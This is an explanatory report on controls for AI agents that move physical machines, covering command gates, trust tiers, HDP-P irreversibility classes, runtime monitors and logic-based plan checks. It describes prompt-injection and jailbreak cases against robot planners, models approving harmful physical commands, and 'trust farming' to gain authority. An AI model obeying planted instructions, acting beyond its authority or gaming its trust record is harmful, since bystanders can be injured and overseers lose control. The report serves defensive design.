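# Controls on Physical Actuation by AI Agents: Trust Tiers, Human Confirmation and Independent Emergency Stops

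## How an AI agent's command becomes motion

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a web search or a file editor. Some developers now give agents tools that move machines such as robot arms, mobile robots, vehicles and excavators. An actuator is a part, such as a motor, valve, brake or gripper, that turns a command into a physical effect. Controls on actuation determine which of the agent's commands reach an actuator, and they stop the machine when something goes wrong. These controls have to work before or during the motion because a crushed hand can't be restored afterwards, as a deleted file can be from a backup.

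Machines of this kind are still uncommon. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million, and most deployed robots are still single-purpose units that repeat one task. The newer kind has reached factories in pilots. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, November 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind model that turns images and language into robot movement. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarised the developer's account of a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The humanoid robot Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them, succeeding 96% of the time. The trial is a proof of concept, and DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, so the figure is a poor guide to rare errors.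 Rare errors add up, since a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements (Rachman et al., 2026).

### From instruction to actuator

One example is a wheeled robot with one arm that shares a workshop with people. Its agent is allowed only to look around, drive, lift a box and cut a plastic strap. The tool at the end of the arm moves at up to 1 metre per second. (All numbers for this robot are illustrative.) A worker tells the robot to bring the box from bench two to the packing table and open it.

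The model turns this instruction into a plan: look at bench two, drive there, lift the box, drive to the table, cut the strap. For each step, it calls a named skill. For the last step, it calls "cut strap" and specifies the box, the location and a speed limit. Planning software then computes a trajectory, which gives the position of every joint at every moment of the cut. The motion controller repeatedly compares the measured joint positions with the trajectory and calculates a correction. The motor drive, a power electronics unit, converts that correction into the electric current that turns the motor.

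Real systems divide the work in a similar way. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes one model that plans the steps and tracks progress, and another that produces the movements. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that developers can declare the movement model, or a robot's existing navigation functions, as tools for the planner to call. In the demonstration, the planner ran Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, through Spot's own functions for navigation and arm movement. *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter version for a 30-tonne excavator, tested only in simulation. A language model proposes a skill, a destination, a target and a speed. A separate trusted program generates the motion of the swing, boom, arm and bucket, and a hydraulic controller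 follows it.

The named skill is important for safety because it is the last point at which a command is readable. A command gate, meaning software between the agent and the machine that permits, refuses or holds each command, can compare "cut strap, box 14, packing table" with a list of permissions. Some robots have no such point. In the humanoid system described in robot maker Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the planning layer passes on "semantic latents", strings of numbers that the next neural network interprets. A builder would have to place the gate earlier, on the instruction in words, or later, on the joint positions. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists several systems that keep a readable point. One separates tool calls from the continuous stream of motion, and another gates each tool call and returns a record of what the machine did.

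### Time scales and the place of the permission check

A large general-purpose model takes seconds to respond. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Luna as a safety reviewer for a robot arm, and each call took about 20 seconds. Whole tasks in the paper's simulator, with two stronger models as planners, took 245 seconds on average. The stages below the model run far faster.

| Stage | What it passes on | Typical time per cycle | Published example |
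|---|---|---|---|
| Model's plan | A named skill with its details | Seconds | About 20 s per call for GPT-6 Luna as a reviewer (Zhu and colleagues) |
| Command gate | The same command, or a refusal | 10 to 100 ms | 0.5 ms median for the rule check alone (Heydari Shahna and colleagues) |
| Trajectory or learned motion policy | Joint positions | Milliseconds to tenths of a second | 5 ms (Figure) |
| Motion controller | Corrections | 1 to 10 ms | 1 ms (Figure); 10 ms in the excavator simulation |
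| Drive and actuator | Current, then force | About 1 ms or less | |

These figures are orders of magnitude, and individual systems vary. The first version of Helix ran a fairly small planning model seven to nine times a second, according to *Leap-VLA* (2026). A machine can also run slower than its stated rate. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) describes an arm whose motion policy sends ten joint targets at a time, enough for about 333 ms of movement at the intended 30 targets per second. Bench tests measured 18.5 to 19.9 targets per second, a rate at which the same ten take about half a second. Builders should therefore measure the delay on the finished machine.

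Delay matters because the arm keeps moving. At 1 metre per second the workshop robot's tool covers 1 mm in a millisecond, 5 cm during a 50 ms gate check and, in principle, 20 metres during a 20-second model call. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, gives the usual conservative formula for the clearance that a moving machine needs:

d = vτ + v²/(2a) + m

Here v is speed, τ the delay before braking begins, a the braking deceleration and m a safety margin. At 1 m/s, with a delay of 0.1 s, braking at 2 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m, the workshop robot needs 0.55 m. With a delay of 1 s, it needs 1.45 m. A large model that takes many seconds to respond is therefore too slow to stop an arm safely near a person.

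Timing rules out putting the permission check right next to the motor, where it might seem safest because nothing could bypass it. A motor loop that runs a thousand times a second needs a new correction every millisecond, and if the correction comes late, the arm continues on an old one. The excavator gate took a median of 0.5 ms per test case, but one in twenty took 2.58 ms or more, which would overrun such a loop. At a higher level of control, the same few milliseconds only delay the start of a movement that lasts several seconds.

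The motor loop also lacks the information needed to determine whether an action is permitted. It receives joint angles and torques, but not which strap the robot is cutting or who approved the cut. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) gives the example of a kettle, where the tilt and the flow are the same whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand.

A single check at the start cannot catch a limit or permission that fails during a long movement. In the excavator study, the bucket began to empty 11.3 seconds after the gate had released the command. Heydari Shahna and colleagues therefore added a runtime monitor, a program that checks the motion while it runs and interrupts it when a limit or permission fails. Their monitor repeated the permission check every 10 ms of simulated time. The motor loop below the monitor needs no permission logic, because it only has to follow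 the stopping motion when one arrives.

This division weakens when a general-purpose model issues movements directly, without a trained motion policy beneath it. *RoboMATCH* (2026) observes that designers of such systems cannot fix the timing of decisions in advance, because different stages of a task need different amounts of control. The gate then has to check many short movements, and speed becomes the main obstacle. Zhu and colleagues addressed this by replacing the 20-second reviewer with a small model that only returns a score. With this model, the average simulated run grew from 245 to 249 seconds.

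### Four ways a command goes wrong

The agent's plan may be mistaken, someone may have planted an instruction in what the agent reads, the permission may have lapsed, or the hardware may fail.

The best recent evidence on mistaken plans comes from Zhu and colleagues, who tested six leading models on 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks. Without added safeguards, the harm rate ranged from 9% for Gemini 4 Argon in simulation to 77% (ten of thirteen runs) for Grok 4.7 on the physical arm. These rates should be interpreted cautiously because the researchers deliberately chose hazardous scenes, counted dangerous situations as well as actual damage, and ran each physical task once per configuration. In one run, GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk directly over a power strip. A collision check would have passed the route because the arm hit nothing. In an earlier test of models' judgement, researchers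 at King's College London and Carnegie Mellon University found that every model they tried approved at least one command that could cause serious harm, as reported in The Robot Report's *Popular AI models aren’t ready to safely run robots, say CMU researchers* (2025). In the workshop, a model might plan to cut the strap that holds a stack of steel pipes upright, after mistaking it for the strap on the box.

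A planted instruction reaches the agent through something it reads while working, such as a label, a screen or a document, and the model treats it as an order. In one simulated run by Zhu and colleagues, text on a tablet led GPT-6.1 Sol to lift a knife when the user had asked for the ketchup. This was the only attack that succeeded against the stronger models. Weak models are easier to manipulate. Heydari Shahna and colleagues gave two small language models 30 manipulated prompts each, in two versions, and without a gate 29 or 30 of every 30 led to an unauthorised command. Barez reports from his own tests that people have also talked language-model robots into hazardous acts. A gate that does not depend on the model's judgement protects against both planted instructions and persuasion if the agent is not permitted to perform the act. It gives much less protection when the attacker wants something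 the agent is permitted to do, such as cutting a different strap.

Even when the plan is sound and the instruction genuine, permission can lapse if circumstances change after approval. In the excavator simulation, the operator closed a dumping site half a second after the system had validated the command, and the system dispatched it about half a second later. Gates that did not recheck the current permission let the machine tip its whole load, between 1.0 and 1.7 tonnes of soil, into the closed site. Similarly, in the workshop, a supervisor might withdraw permission to cut while the robot is still driving to the table, because visitors have come in.

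Hardware can fail without anyone making a bad decision, as when a brake slips, a cable breaks or a valve sticks. Sensor faults are harder to notice because the machine may keep running as usual. STATE16's founder, Or, calls this a silent failure and gives the example of a warehouse robot whose map is out of date. The model proposes a shortcut through an aisle that looks free. The instruction itself is harmless, so a check on its meaning passes it, and the controller may accept the speed because it relies on the same map. The command should still be refused, but only a gate that checks whether the evidence about the surroundings is recent and reliable can refuse it.

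### Authorisation and functional safety

Authorisation determines whether an agent may carry out a particular action at a given place and time, and on whose authority. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) assigns this decision to a layer between the agent's intention and the physical execution, which also handles human approval, interruption and logging. Authority can be graded, with each kind of command requiring a minimum trust tier.

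Functional safety is the engineering discipline of making safety functions reliable enough given the harm they prevent. A typical safety function slows a robot arm when a laser scanner detects a person nearby. Engineers estimate how often the function's parts will fail dangerously, duplicate the most important ones, and design the rest so that a fault leads to a safe state. They do not consider who sent the arm's command or why.

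Permission checks and safety functions guard against different failures. Suppose the workshop robot cuts the strap around the pipes. The tool stays below 1 metre per second, its force stays within limits and the scanner detects nobody in its zone. The pipes still fall even though every safety function works, and a better scanner would not have prevented it. Now suppose the brake in the elbow joint slips during a lift that a supervisor has properly approved. The slip is not a command, so the gate cannot refuse it, however strict the permissions are. The arm sinks unless some device detects the movement and holds the load.

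Hansen and Xu report that Google DeepMind's planner halts a humanoid when a person is near and resumes when the area is clear. This is a useful additional layer but a poor substitute for a safety function, because it relies on the same model whose errors the safety function must guard against. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model card for one of Google DeepMind's movement models, recommends the more conservative approach of combining a reasoning model for checks on meaning, low-level controllers for collisions, balance and force, and functional safety mechanisms specific to the hardware.

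In *A runtime that sits between an LLM and physical actuation*, posted on the Open Robotics forum, a developer named Julio describes a small working version. A fixed set of rules checks each proposed action against the limits that the integrator has declared for the device. The device's own safety function runs underneath, independent of the model. Julio has run it on a small mobile robot, a television and a robot vacuum cleaner, which shows that one gate can serve different devices, but none of these resembles a heavy industrial machine.

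Several layers of protection help less if the same fault can defeat them all. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier alone. A hazard can get through if the holes line up. In Zhu and colleagues' system, the planner and all three of its gates assess the scene from camera images, so a smeared lens could cause errors in all of them at once. A laser scanner with its own wiring to the stop circuit would not be affected by the smeared lens.

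## Sorting commands by possible harm and setting the minimum trust tier

Before a command gate can decide whether an agent may carry out a command, people have to set the agent's level of authority, called its trust tier, and the level each command requires. An irreversibility class grades a command by how far people can undo its physical effect and how much harm it can do. Several small groups published schemes for trust tiers, irreversibility classes or both in 2026, but none is an adopted standard.

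### Identity, record and authority

People use the word "trust" for three properties of an agent: proof that the agent sending a command is the one it claims to be, its record of past behavior, and the authority a responsible person has delegated to it. An agent can have one of these without the others. The workshop robot's agent might prove its identity with a cryptographic key and have carried 5,000 boxes without a mishap, but still have no permission to cut straps. A supervisor might also let a newly installed agent with no record cut one strap while she watches.

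The drafts of the Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP), a proposed protocol for traffic between AI agents and servers, record proof of identity and behaviour in separate fields. Hood (2026), in *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, defines three trust tiers, which grade only the proof of identity. A Tier 1 agent has passed a cryptographic check, for example that whoever registered it controls the internet domain they claim. A Tier 2 agent merely states which organisation it belongs to, and a Tier 3 agent is experimental and may not run in production. A separate trust score from 0 to 1 grades behaviour, and new agents should start between 0.40 and 0.60. Hood forbids implementers to conflate tier and score, and gives the example of a Tier 1 agent with a poor score of 0.30 and a Tier 2 agent with a good score of 0.85.

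Authority is a separate list of permitted actions. *Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP)* (Hood, 2026) requires a responsible person or organisation to grant it when the agent is registered, and the agent cannot extend it later. Weak proof of identity restricts the list, so a Tier 2 agent without a further certificate may only query documents and knowledge. Strong proof keeps impostors out and shows investigators whom to hold responsible. It does not make a cut safer, because a fully verified agent can still mistake the strap around the steel pipes for the strap on the box.

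A builder therefore needs all three. Any authority requires identity. A person uses the record to decide whether to extend or withdraw authority. The gate compares authority with the command. From here on, "trust tier" means a level of authority, and a higher number means more authority.

### The minimum-tier rule

A command passes only if the agent's tier is at least the minimum for that command in the present situation:

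tier(agent) ≥ minimum(command, situation)

The rule should account for the situation because the same command can be harmless in an empty room and dangerous in a crowded one. Information about the situation has to come from sensors or records that the agent cannot alter. If that information is missing or out of date, the gate should assume the worst case, since people may have entered an aisle that an old map shows as empty. A command that passes this check still has to meet every other limit on speed, force and location.

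Agents often pass tasks to other agents, which could let a low-tier agent use the permissions of a higher tier. If the workshop's scheduling agent may not order cuts, it should not be able to get one made by asking the robot's agent. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a design for software agents that prevents this by applying the lowest tier held by any agent in the chain of delegation.

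Tier numbers are easy to get wrong because Hood's tier 1 is the best-verified level, whereas AWS's T1 is the lowest. Hood's *AGTP-API* (2026) lets a server negotiate new functions with an agent only if the agent's tier is "greater than or equal to" a configured minimum. The default minimum is 1, which Hood describes as the strictest setting, but read literally, the condition also admits the less-verified tiers 2 and 3. A builder can catch such a mistake with a single test in which an agent from the least-trusted tier sends a high-harm command and the gate has to refuse it.

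### HDP-P's irreversibility classes

The most detailed scheme for physical commands is Helixar Labs' *HDP-P* (2026), version 0.1 of a specification from a small security company. It sorts every command into four classes and requires more authorisation for each successive class.

| Class | Meaning | Examples | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully reversible, no lasting physical change | Reading a sensor, holding position | An ordinary delegation token |
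| 1 | Reversible with effort | Picking and placing an object, opening a door | A valid token for this robot, and a log entry |
| 2 | Not practically reversible | Cutting material, dispensing fluid | The same, plus confirmation before the motion by the person who delegated the authority |
| 3 | Irreversible and potentially harmful | Surgical incision, forceful contact with living tissue | Forbidden unless the token explicitly allows it and two people confirm |

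The delegation token is a small file that a person signs with a private key. Any later change invalidates the signature, and the token expires after a set time. The published example authorises one robot arm to pick and place parts in one assembly cell. It limits force to 50 newtons and speed to 0.25 metres per second, excludes two zones, sets class 1 as the ceiling and forbids the agent to pass its authority to other robots. The token also contains the arm's hardware identifier and a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the model's weights, so a copy is useless on another robot and replacing the model invalidates the token. The hash check suits a model stored on the robot, because a builder who rents a model over the internet has no weights to hash.

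Before each command runs, software between the agent and the actuator checks the signature, the list of permitted tools, the class ceiling and the hardware identifier. In Helixar Labs' demonstration, the software blocked a planted command sent through Gemma 4, an open Google model, on a small computer. The command was class 3 and outside the token's scope, so it was one of the easiest attacks to catch. A planted command that used a permitted tool and stayed under the class ceiling would have passed these checks.

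The classes are flawed because they mostly measure reversibility and account for harm only at class 3. Cutting the strap on a cardboard box is irreversible but does almost no harm, while swinging a steel bar past someone's head is dangerous even though it is fully reversible if the bar misses. Grading reversibility and harm separately, then taking the higher grade, would classify both commands correctly.

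Helixar Labs' own hypothetical case shows the difficulty. A logistics robot's model misreads a scene and orders a fast move towards an occupied bay. The software grades the move as class 2 and waits for a person to confirm it. A collision at speed would fit class 3 better, since that class covers forceful contact with living tissue. The token in the example caps speed at 0.25 metres per second and bars the robot from a personnel zone. A gate should refuse outright any command that breaks such limits, whatever its class, so that a hurried supervisor cannot approve it.

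Helixar Labs requires the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates models and robots, to assign each command's class based on the real state of the surroundings, because a motion that is safe in simulation may be dangerous in the real world. But if a language model in that layer chooses the class, a model that misjudges a command also decides how strictly the gate treats it. A fixed table that people maintain, combined with independent sensor data, avoids this problem. Helixar Labs leaves open whether one table can serve surgical robots, factories and cars.

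### The workshop robot's table

The table below grades the workshop robot's four skills and a stop command using HDP-P's numbers. Each gets the higher of its grades for irreversibility and harm. The distances and tiers are illustrative.

| Command | Situation | Class | Minimum tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Any | None | None |
| Look around | Any | 0 | 0 |
| Drive | Nobody within 3 m | 1 | 1 |
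| Drive | Somebody within 3 m, or no current scanner data | 2 | 2 |
| Lift box | Nobody within reach of the arm | 1 | 1 |
| Lift box | Somebody within reach | 2 | 2 |
| Cut strap | At the packing table, nobody within reach | 2 | 2 |
| Cut strap | Anywhere else, or somebody within reach | 3 | 3 |

Suppose a tier 1 agent is driving a box across an empty workshop when a packer walks in and comes within 3 metres. The drive command rises from class 1 to class 2, which requires at least tier 2, so the agent is no longer authorised to give it. The gate refuses any new drive command without sending it to a person, as it does whenever an agent's tier is below the minimum. The runtime monitor has to stop the command already under way. The agent can wait or look for another route. If the agent had tier 2, the command would go to a person for confirmation.

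The distance must leave the robot enough room to stop. At 1 metre per second, with the delay, braking and margin used earlier, it needs 0.55 metres. Stopping takes 0.6 seconds, during which a packer walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second covers another 0.9 metres. The minimum is therefore about 1.45 metres, and a boundary at 3 metres leaves some room for late detection.

In a busy workshop somebody is nearly always within 3 metres, so a person would have to confirm almost every drive. Making the command less dangerous is often better than giving the agent more authority. At 0.25 metres per second the robot needs only about 0.24 metres to stop, including the margin, so a separate "drive slowly" skill could reasonably stay in class 1 with people around.

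The rows for cutting depend on location for a similar reason. A rule such as "class 2 if the strap is on a box" relies on the agent to recognise the box, and an agent that misidentifies the pipes will also get the class wrong. The robot's position is much easier to verify independently. If nobody stores pipes at the packing table, the location limit prevents that accident without relying on the model's judgement.

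### Harmless steps, harmful sequences

A table like this grades one command at a time, so it misses harm that builds up over several commands. Suppose the agent stacks five boxes on the packing table, one by one. Each lift is class 1 and reversible, but the finished stack is 2 metres high and leans over the packer's chair. In a chemical plant, an agent might open an acid valve and later a bleach valve. It could close either one again, but with both open the liquids mix and give off chlorine gas.

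The gate can catch some of these cases if it tracks the effects of earlier commands and grades the state that the next one would create. The third box would then be class 2 because it makes the stack unstable, and a rule could forbid opening one valve while the other is open. *AGTP Standard Extended Method Vocabulary* (Hood, 2026) contains a rule of this kind for software. An agent may generate code and may run a registered procedure, but it may not execute generated code without an intervening review.

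Such rules cover only the combinations that someone has thought of. A gate can also grade the whole plan before the first step, but that works only if the agent follows the plan. Two agents with separate gates can defeat both methods if each opens one valve. The record of what is open, stacked or switched on therefore has to cover the whole workspace, including changes that people make by hand.

### SINT, RCAN and AGTP's missing machine commands

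In *SINT Protocol* (2026), a preprint from SINT Labs, a single gateway sorts every request into one of four approval tiers (observe, prepare, act and commit). These tiers grade requests, so they serve the same purpose as HDP-P's classes. The gateway also checks the agent's signed permissions and compares the request with limits on speed, force and location, including how hard a robot may press on each part of the human body.

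In SINT Labs' tests, the gateway added no more than 5.1 ms of delay in 99% of 600 runs, which is short enough for a robot control loop that runs every 10 ms. Only about six runs were slower, so the figure is a rough guide to the worst delays. The test also ran on an Apple M3 Pro, a fast laptop chip, and kept its records in memory. A slower robot computer that has to write each record to disk will probably take longer. SINT Labs acknowledges that nobody has yet validated the system on a real robot, and that its thresholds for detecting changes in an agent's behaviour are rules of thumb.

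It also warns that frequent approval requests could overburden operators. This is a drawback of setting minimum tiers too high. If the workshop robot lifts 400 boxes a day and each lift needs a 20-second approval, a supervisor spends more than two hours a day approving them.

RCAN's *Physical AI Safety. At the protocol layer* describes a robot command protocol in which the owner sets a minimum confidence for each type of command. The protocol rejects any command for which the model reports a lower confidence. In the sample configuration, the minimum is 0.70 for streaming camera images, 0.85 for navigating and 0.90 for manipulating objects. The sample also requires a person's signed authorisation for all manipulation, but for navigation only when people are nearby. However, a single setting for manipulation is coarse because it applies the same requirements to lifting a box and cutting a strap.

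Unlike SINT Labs, RCAN reports that its mechanisms already run on physical robots, through an open-source program called OpenCastor on small computers such as the Raspberry Pi 5. Measurements of how often the confidence gate rejects commands and how long human authorisation takes are still in progress. The sample's minimum confidence of 0.50 for the emergency stop needs correction before anyone copies it, because a gate that applied it would block a stop that the model rated at 0.49. A request to stop should never need a minimum confidence or tier.

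AGTP has the most elaborate identity rules but no commands for machines. Hood's extended vocabulary lists 50 methods, from FETCH and TRANSLATE to PURCHASE and RUN, and none of them moves a physical object. The core protocol's "mechanics" verbs are operations such as EXECUTE, DELEGATE and CONFIRM. An earlier version of the core draft, also by Hood (2026), mentions TURN, OPEN and TAKE as candidates but leaves them undefined because their meaning depends too much on context. Its suggested industry vocabularies cover health care, finance, law and computing infrastructure. A robot maker could add custom methods, and AGTP-API lets a server label each function as informational, reversible or irreversible. The examples of irreversible effects are a sent email, a charged payment and shipped goods, and there is no label for injury.

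These documents have limited standing. Anyone may post a draft with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops internet standards, and one person submitted the AGTP drafts. The IETF's document tracker lists Hood's extended vocabulary as expired in October 2026 and *AGTP-API* as replaced by another draft. HDP-P is not yet an IETF draft. A builder can borrow ideas from these proposals, but complying with any of them is not evidence that a machine is safe.

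### Stated confidence as a condition

A confidence threshold relies on a number from the same model whose errors the gate is supposed to catch, so it is not a direct measure of risk. RCAN claims that no model can get a low-confidence manipulation command through, even by rephrasing it, but this holds only for commands that the model itself rates low. If the model mistakes the pipe strap for the box strap and reports 0.97 confidence, the command passes.

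Even a well-calibrated confidence score gives little protection at these levels. If a model is well calibrated, nine in ten of the commands it rates at 0.90 succeed, so a gate with a threshold of 0.90 lets through commands that fail one time in ten. That may be acceptable for picking up a box, where a failure usually means a second attempt, but not for using a blade near people.

Success may also be the wrong thing to measure, because a model can be rightly confident that it will complete a task and still overlook a hazard. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra carried the milk over the power strip, a route that was reasonable for delivering a cup. That confidence also offers little protection against a planted instruction, since the model may be quite sure how to carry it out.

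A confidence threshold is easy to add and catches commands the model reports doubt about. Builders can also correct the model's stated confidence using past results. If commands rated around 0.95 have succeeded only 80% of the time, the gate should treat 0.95 as 0.80. AWS's design compares stated confidence with past accuracy and penalises overconfident failures at twice the normal rate. This works for common commands with many results, but poorly for rare and dangerous ones, where there are few failures to learn from. Builders therefore have good reason to refuse low-confidence commands, but they should not lower the minimum trust tier when confidence is high.

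### Promotion, demotion and the value of a clean record

Many builders would like an agent's tier to rise as it proves reliable. AWS's design does this for software agents. Each agent gets a score from 0 to 100 that combines the accuracy, safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency of its last 50 actions. Every new agent starts at T1, where it can only read and list, and can rise to T4, where it has full access and people review its actions afterwards.

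To move up a level, an agent must keep its score above the entry threshold for the whole window of 50 actions. That threshold is 5 points above the level's lower limit, so that an agent near the limit does not switch back and forth. A detected attack or a drop in safety moves the agent down at once. Safety has its own minimum because a high overall score can hide a low safety score. With AWS's weights, an agent that scored 50 on safety and 100 on everything else would still reach 90 overall, enough for T3, the "trusted" level. If operators reject 30% of the agent's proposed actions, its safety score cannot exceed 70.

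For physical harm, 50 actions are far too few. Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The approximation holds when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 50 actions without a failure, the true failure rate could still be almost 6%, and after 300 it could be 1%. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails no more than once in 10,000 commands, a builder needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. The workshop robot would take 63 working days to complete them at one lift a minute, eight hours a day. One failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000 trials.

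The real requirement is usually even higher, because lifting the same box from the same bench 30,000 times reveals little about other boxes, wet floors or visitors. The trials have to vary in the ways that the work does. Lifting safely also doesn't show that the agent can cut safely, so each command needs its own count, as does each situation that changes the command's class. The agent, or whoever controls it, could also accumulate easy successes to reach a higher tier and then misuse that tier. Sharif (2026) lists countermeasures to such "trust farming" among the security considerations of another draft protocol for agents.

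A new model version restarts the count, because a change that improves most behaviour can introduce a failure the old version never had. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 and 2.5 in 2026, and a builder who adopted each would have had only months to collect evidence on the first. HDP-P's hash of the model's weights helps because someone must authorise the new version. AWS runs every change to an agent's prompt, configuration or tools through a set of tests, and a single unauthorised tool call in a simulated attack blocks the release. These tests can catch known problems quickly, but the number of test cases limits what a clean result proves.

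Defenders of promotion argue that a fleet collects evidence faster, since 100 identical robots need only 300 trials each. That is fair if the robots work in varied places, although a flaw in their shared model can appear in all of them on the same day. Simulation can provide many more trials, to the extent that the simulator reproduces the hazard. Engineers can also argue that a small update does not make all earlier evidence worthless. That is reasonable in principle, but there is no accepted way to decide how much of the old count to keep for a neural network.

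Their strongest point is that a tier can limit the harm from a failure even if it doesn't guarantee a low failure rate. An agent confined to class 1 at low speed may drop boxes, but it has few ways to injure anyone. By that reasoning, promoting an agent on its record suits commands whose failures do little harm, and the results of those failures make the record more informative. For class 2 and above, a named person should grant the tier for a particular task, place and period, using the record as one piece of evidence.

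Demotion needs much less evidence than promotion, because a single serious failure counts far more against a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 than a few hundred successes count for it. But when the agent controls a machine, demotion can't simply take effect instantly. If the agent loses its tier while the arm is holding a box above the table, the gate should refuse new tasks but still let the robot put the box down or hold it safely.

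## Checking a command in rules and simulation before the machine moves

An agent with a high enough trust tier can still send a command that is malformed, too fast or aimed at the wrong object. A pre-execution check tests each proposed command against rules or in simulation before the gate sends it to the machine. It makes sense to start with the tests that need the least computation: valid format, then fixed limits, then logical rules over the whole plan, then a simulation of the motion in the current scene. A command that fails one test doesn't go on to the next.

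### Format and fixed limits

The format test compares the command with a list of known skills and the details each one needs. "Cut strap" needs a box number, a location and a speed limit. If any of these is missing, the gate should refuse the command, because filling it in would mean guessing. Numbers need particular care because a speed of 250 may mean millimetres per second in the model's plan but metres per second in the controller. Some software also passes on a special value, "not a number", when a calculation fails. Any test of whether this value is larger than, smaller than or equal to 1 returns "false". A gate that refuses speeds above 1 therefore lets it through, while a gate that accepts only speeds of at most 1 refuses it.

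The gate should next apply limits on speed, force and location to both the command and the computed trajectory, because a route between two permitted places can cross a forbidden zone. Force is harder to check in advance, since it depends on what the arm touches. The gate can refuse a command that specifies too much force, but a sensor has to enforce the limit during the motion.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) write that small, stable requirements of this kind are easier to specify and enforce than the intent of a new instruction. Their survey of agents that write programs for machines, *When the World Is the Test Suite*, includes the example of DroneServer, which accepts only validated flight commands from a language model. In 110 simulated trials designed to send a drone out of its permitted zone, the model declined 48 commands and the server blocked the other 62.

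Xue Qin's group ran a larger simulation, of an arm on a mobile base, for *Harnessing Embodied Agents*. Their gate first checks whether the robot may use a skill at all, then whether the particular request fits the policy for the current surroundings. It can allow the request, refuse it, pass it to a person or modify it, for example by lowering the speed. Over 1,000 randomised trials it intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions (480 of 499), compared with 59.5% for fixed rules that ignored the surroundings. It refused no legitimate actions, but the simulated policies separated permitted from forbidden actions unusually clearly, and the group expects false refusals in real use. The two checks together took under 1.5 microseconds in 99% of runs, though messages between programs on a real robot would add roughly 100 to 500 microseconds.

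The group also tested whether the gate holds risky commands for approval. In a simulated workspace shared with people, the gate blocked every medium- or high-risk request that lacked approval. When the researchers removed the approval component, 34.2% of such requests went ahead. The test used a random draw in place of a person's decision, so it confirms that the gate acts on the approval signal but doesn't show whether people approve the right commands.

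### Logical rules over the whole plan

A limit applies to one command at a time, but some rules concern the order of several. Engineers often write these in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of steps. Take the workshop rule "Don't cut a strap before you reach the packing table". One translation is:

¬cut W at_table

The sign ¬ means "not", and W ("weak until") means the left side must hold until the right side becomes true, or forever if it never does. Software converts the formula into an automaton, a small state machine that processes the plan step by step. The automaton starts in the state "waiting". It moves to "released" if the robot reaches the table, or to "violated" if the robot cuts before then. The plan to look at bench two, drive there, lift the box, drive to the table and cut the strap ends in "released", so it passes. A plan that cuts the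 strap at bench two ends in "violated".

The formula has a hole, however. Once the robot has been to the table, the automaton stays in "released", and the robot may drive over to the steel pipes and cut their strap. The supervisor probably meant this instead:

G(cut → at_table)

G means "at every step", and the arrow means "only if", so the robot may cut only while it is at the table. Both formulas are plausible readings of the English sentence, and the automaton enforces either one perfectly, so the difficulty is choosing the right one.

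In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2024) used a language model to translate each English rule into a logical formula and had an expert verify it. An automaton then checks every action the agent proposes against the formulas. If an action would break a rule, the system blocks it and tells the agent why, so that the agent can choose another. In a simulated home with up to five rules per task, no run broke a rule when experts had verified the formulas. Without verification, 84% of runs were safe in one set of tasks and 94% in another. When the researchers only put the rules in the agent's prompt, 54% to 62% of runs were safe.

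The researchers repeated the comparison on a Spot robot with up to ten rules per task. The checked agent broke no rules, while the agent with the rules in its prompt was safe in 34% of runs, and in none with more than five rules. The agents ran on GPT-4 from 2023, and newer models would probably follow a written list better. The researchers also tested only two tasks on the robot, and they assumed that the formulas were correct and that nothing would fail mechanically. The trials are good evidence that an automaton enforces its rules, but they don't test what happens when the robot is wrong about where it is.

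### General rules and unforeseen hazards

An expert can verify a fixed list of rules, but can't verify a new list every time the robot's surroundings change. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which writes rules for each scene automatically. The designer supplies general rules, such as "do not harm humans", and a description of the robot's functions. While the robot works, it keeps a map of regions and objects. A separate language model reads the map and applies each general rule to it step by step. In the workshop, it might turn "do not block exits" into "never stop in region 4", because the map shows a fire door there. This model never sees the user's instructions, so they can't make it omit a rule.

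RoboGuard joins the resulting formulas into one and runs the agent's plan through the automaton. It is meant to keep as much of the plan as the rules allow, but the published algorithm leaves a plan unchanged if it passes and otherwise replaces all of it with behaviour derived from the safety rules alone. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the result always satisfies the formulas. They note that actual safety still depends on whether the formulas match what the designer meant.

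RoboGuard was tested in simulation and on a wheeled Jackal robot, in and around an office building, with a planner based on GPT-4o. The attacks were jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training. RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot executed from 92.3% to under 2.5%, without hindering safe plans.

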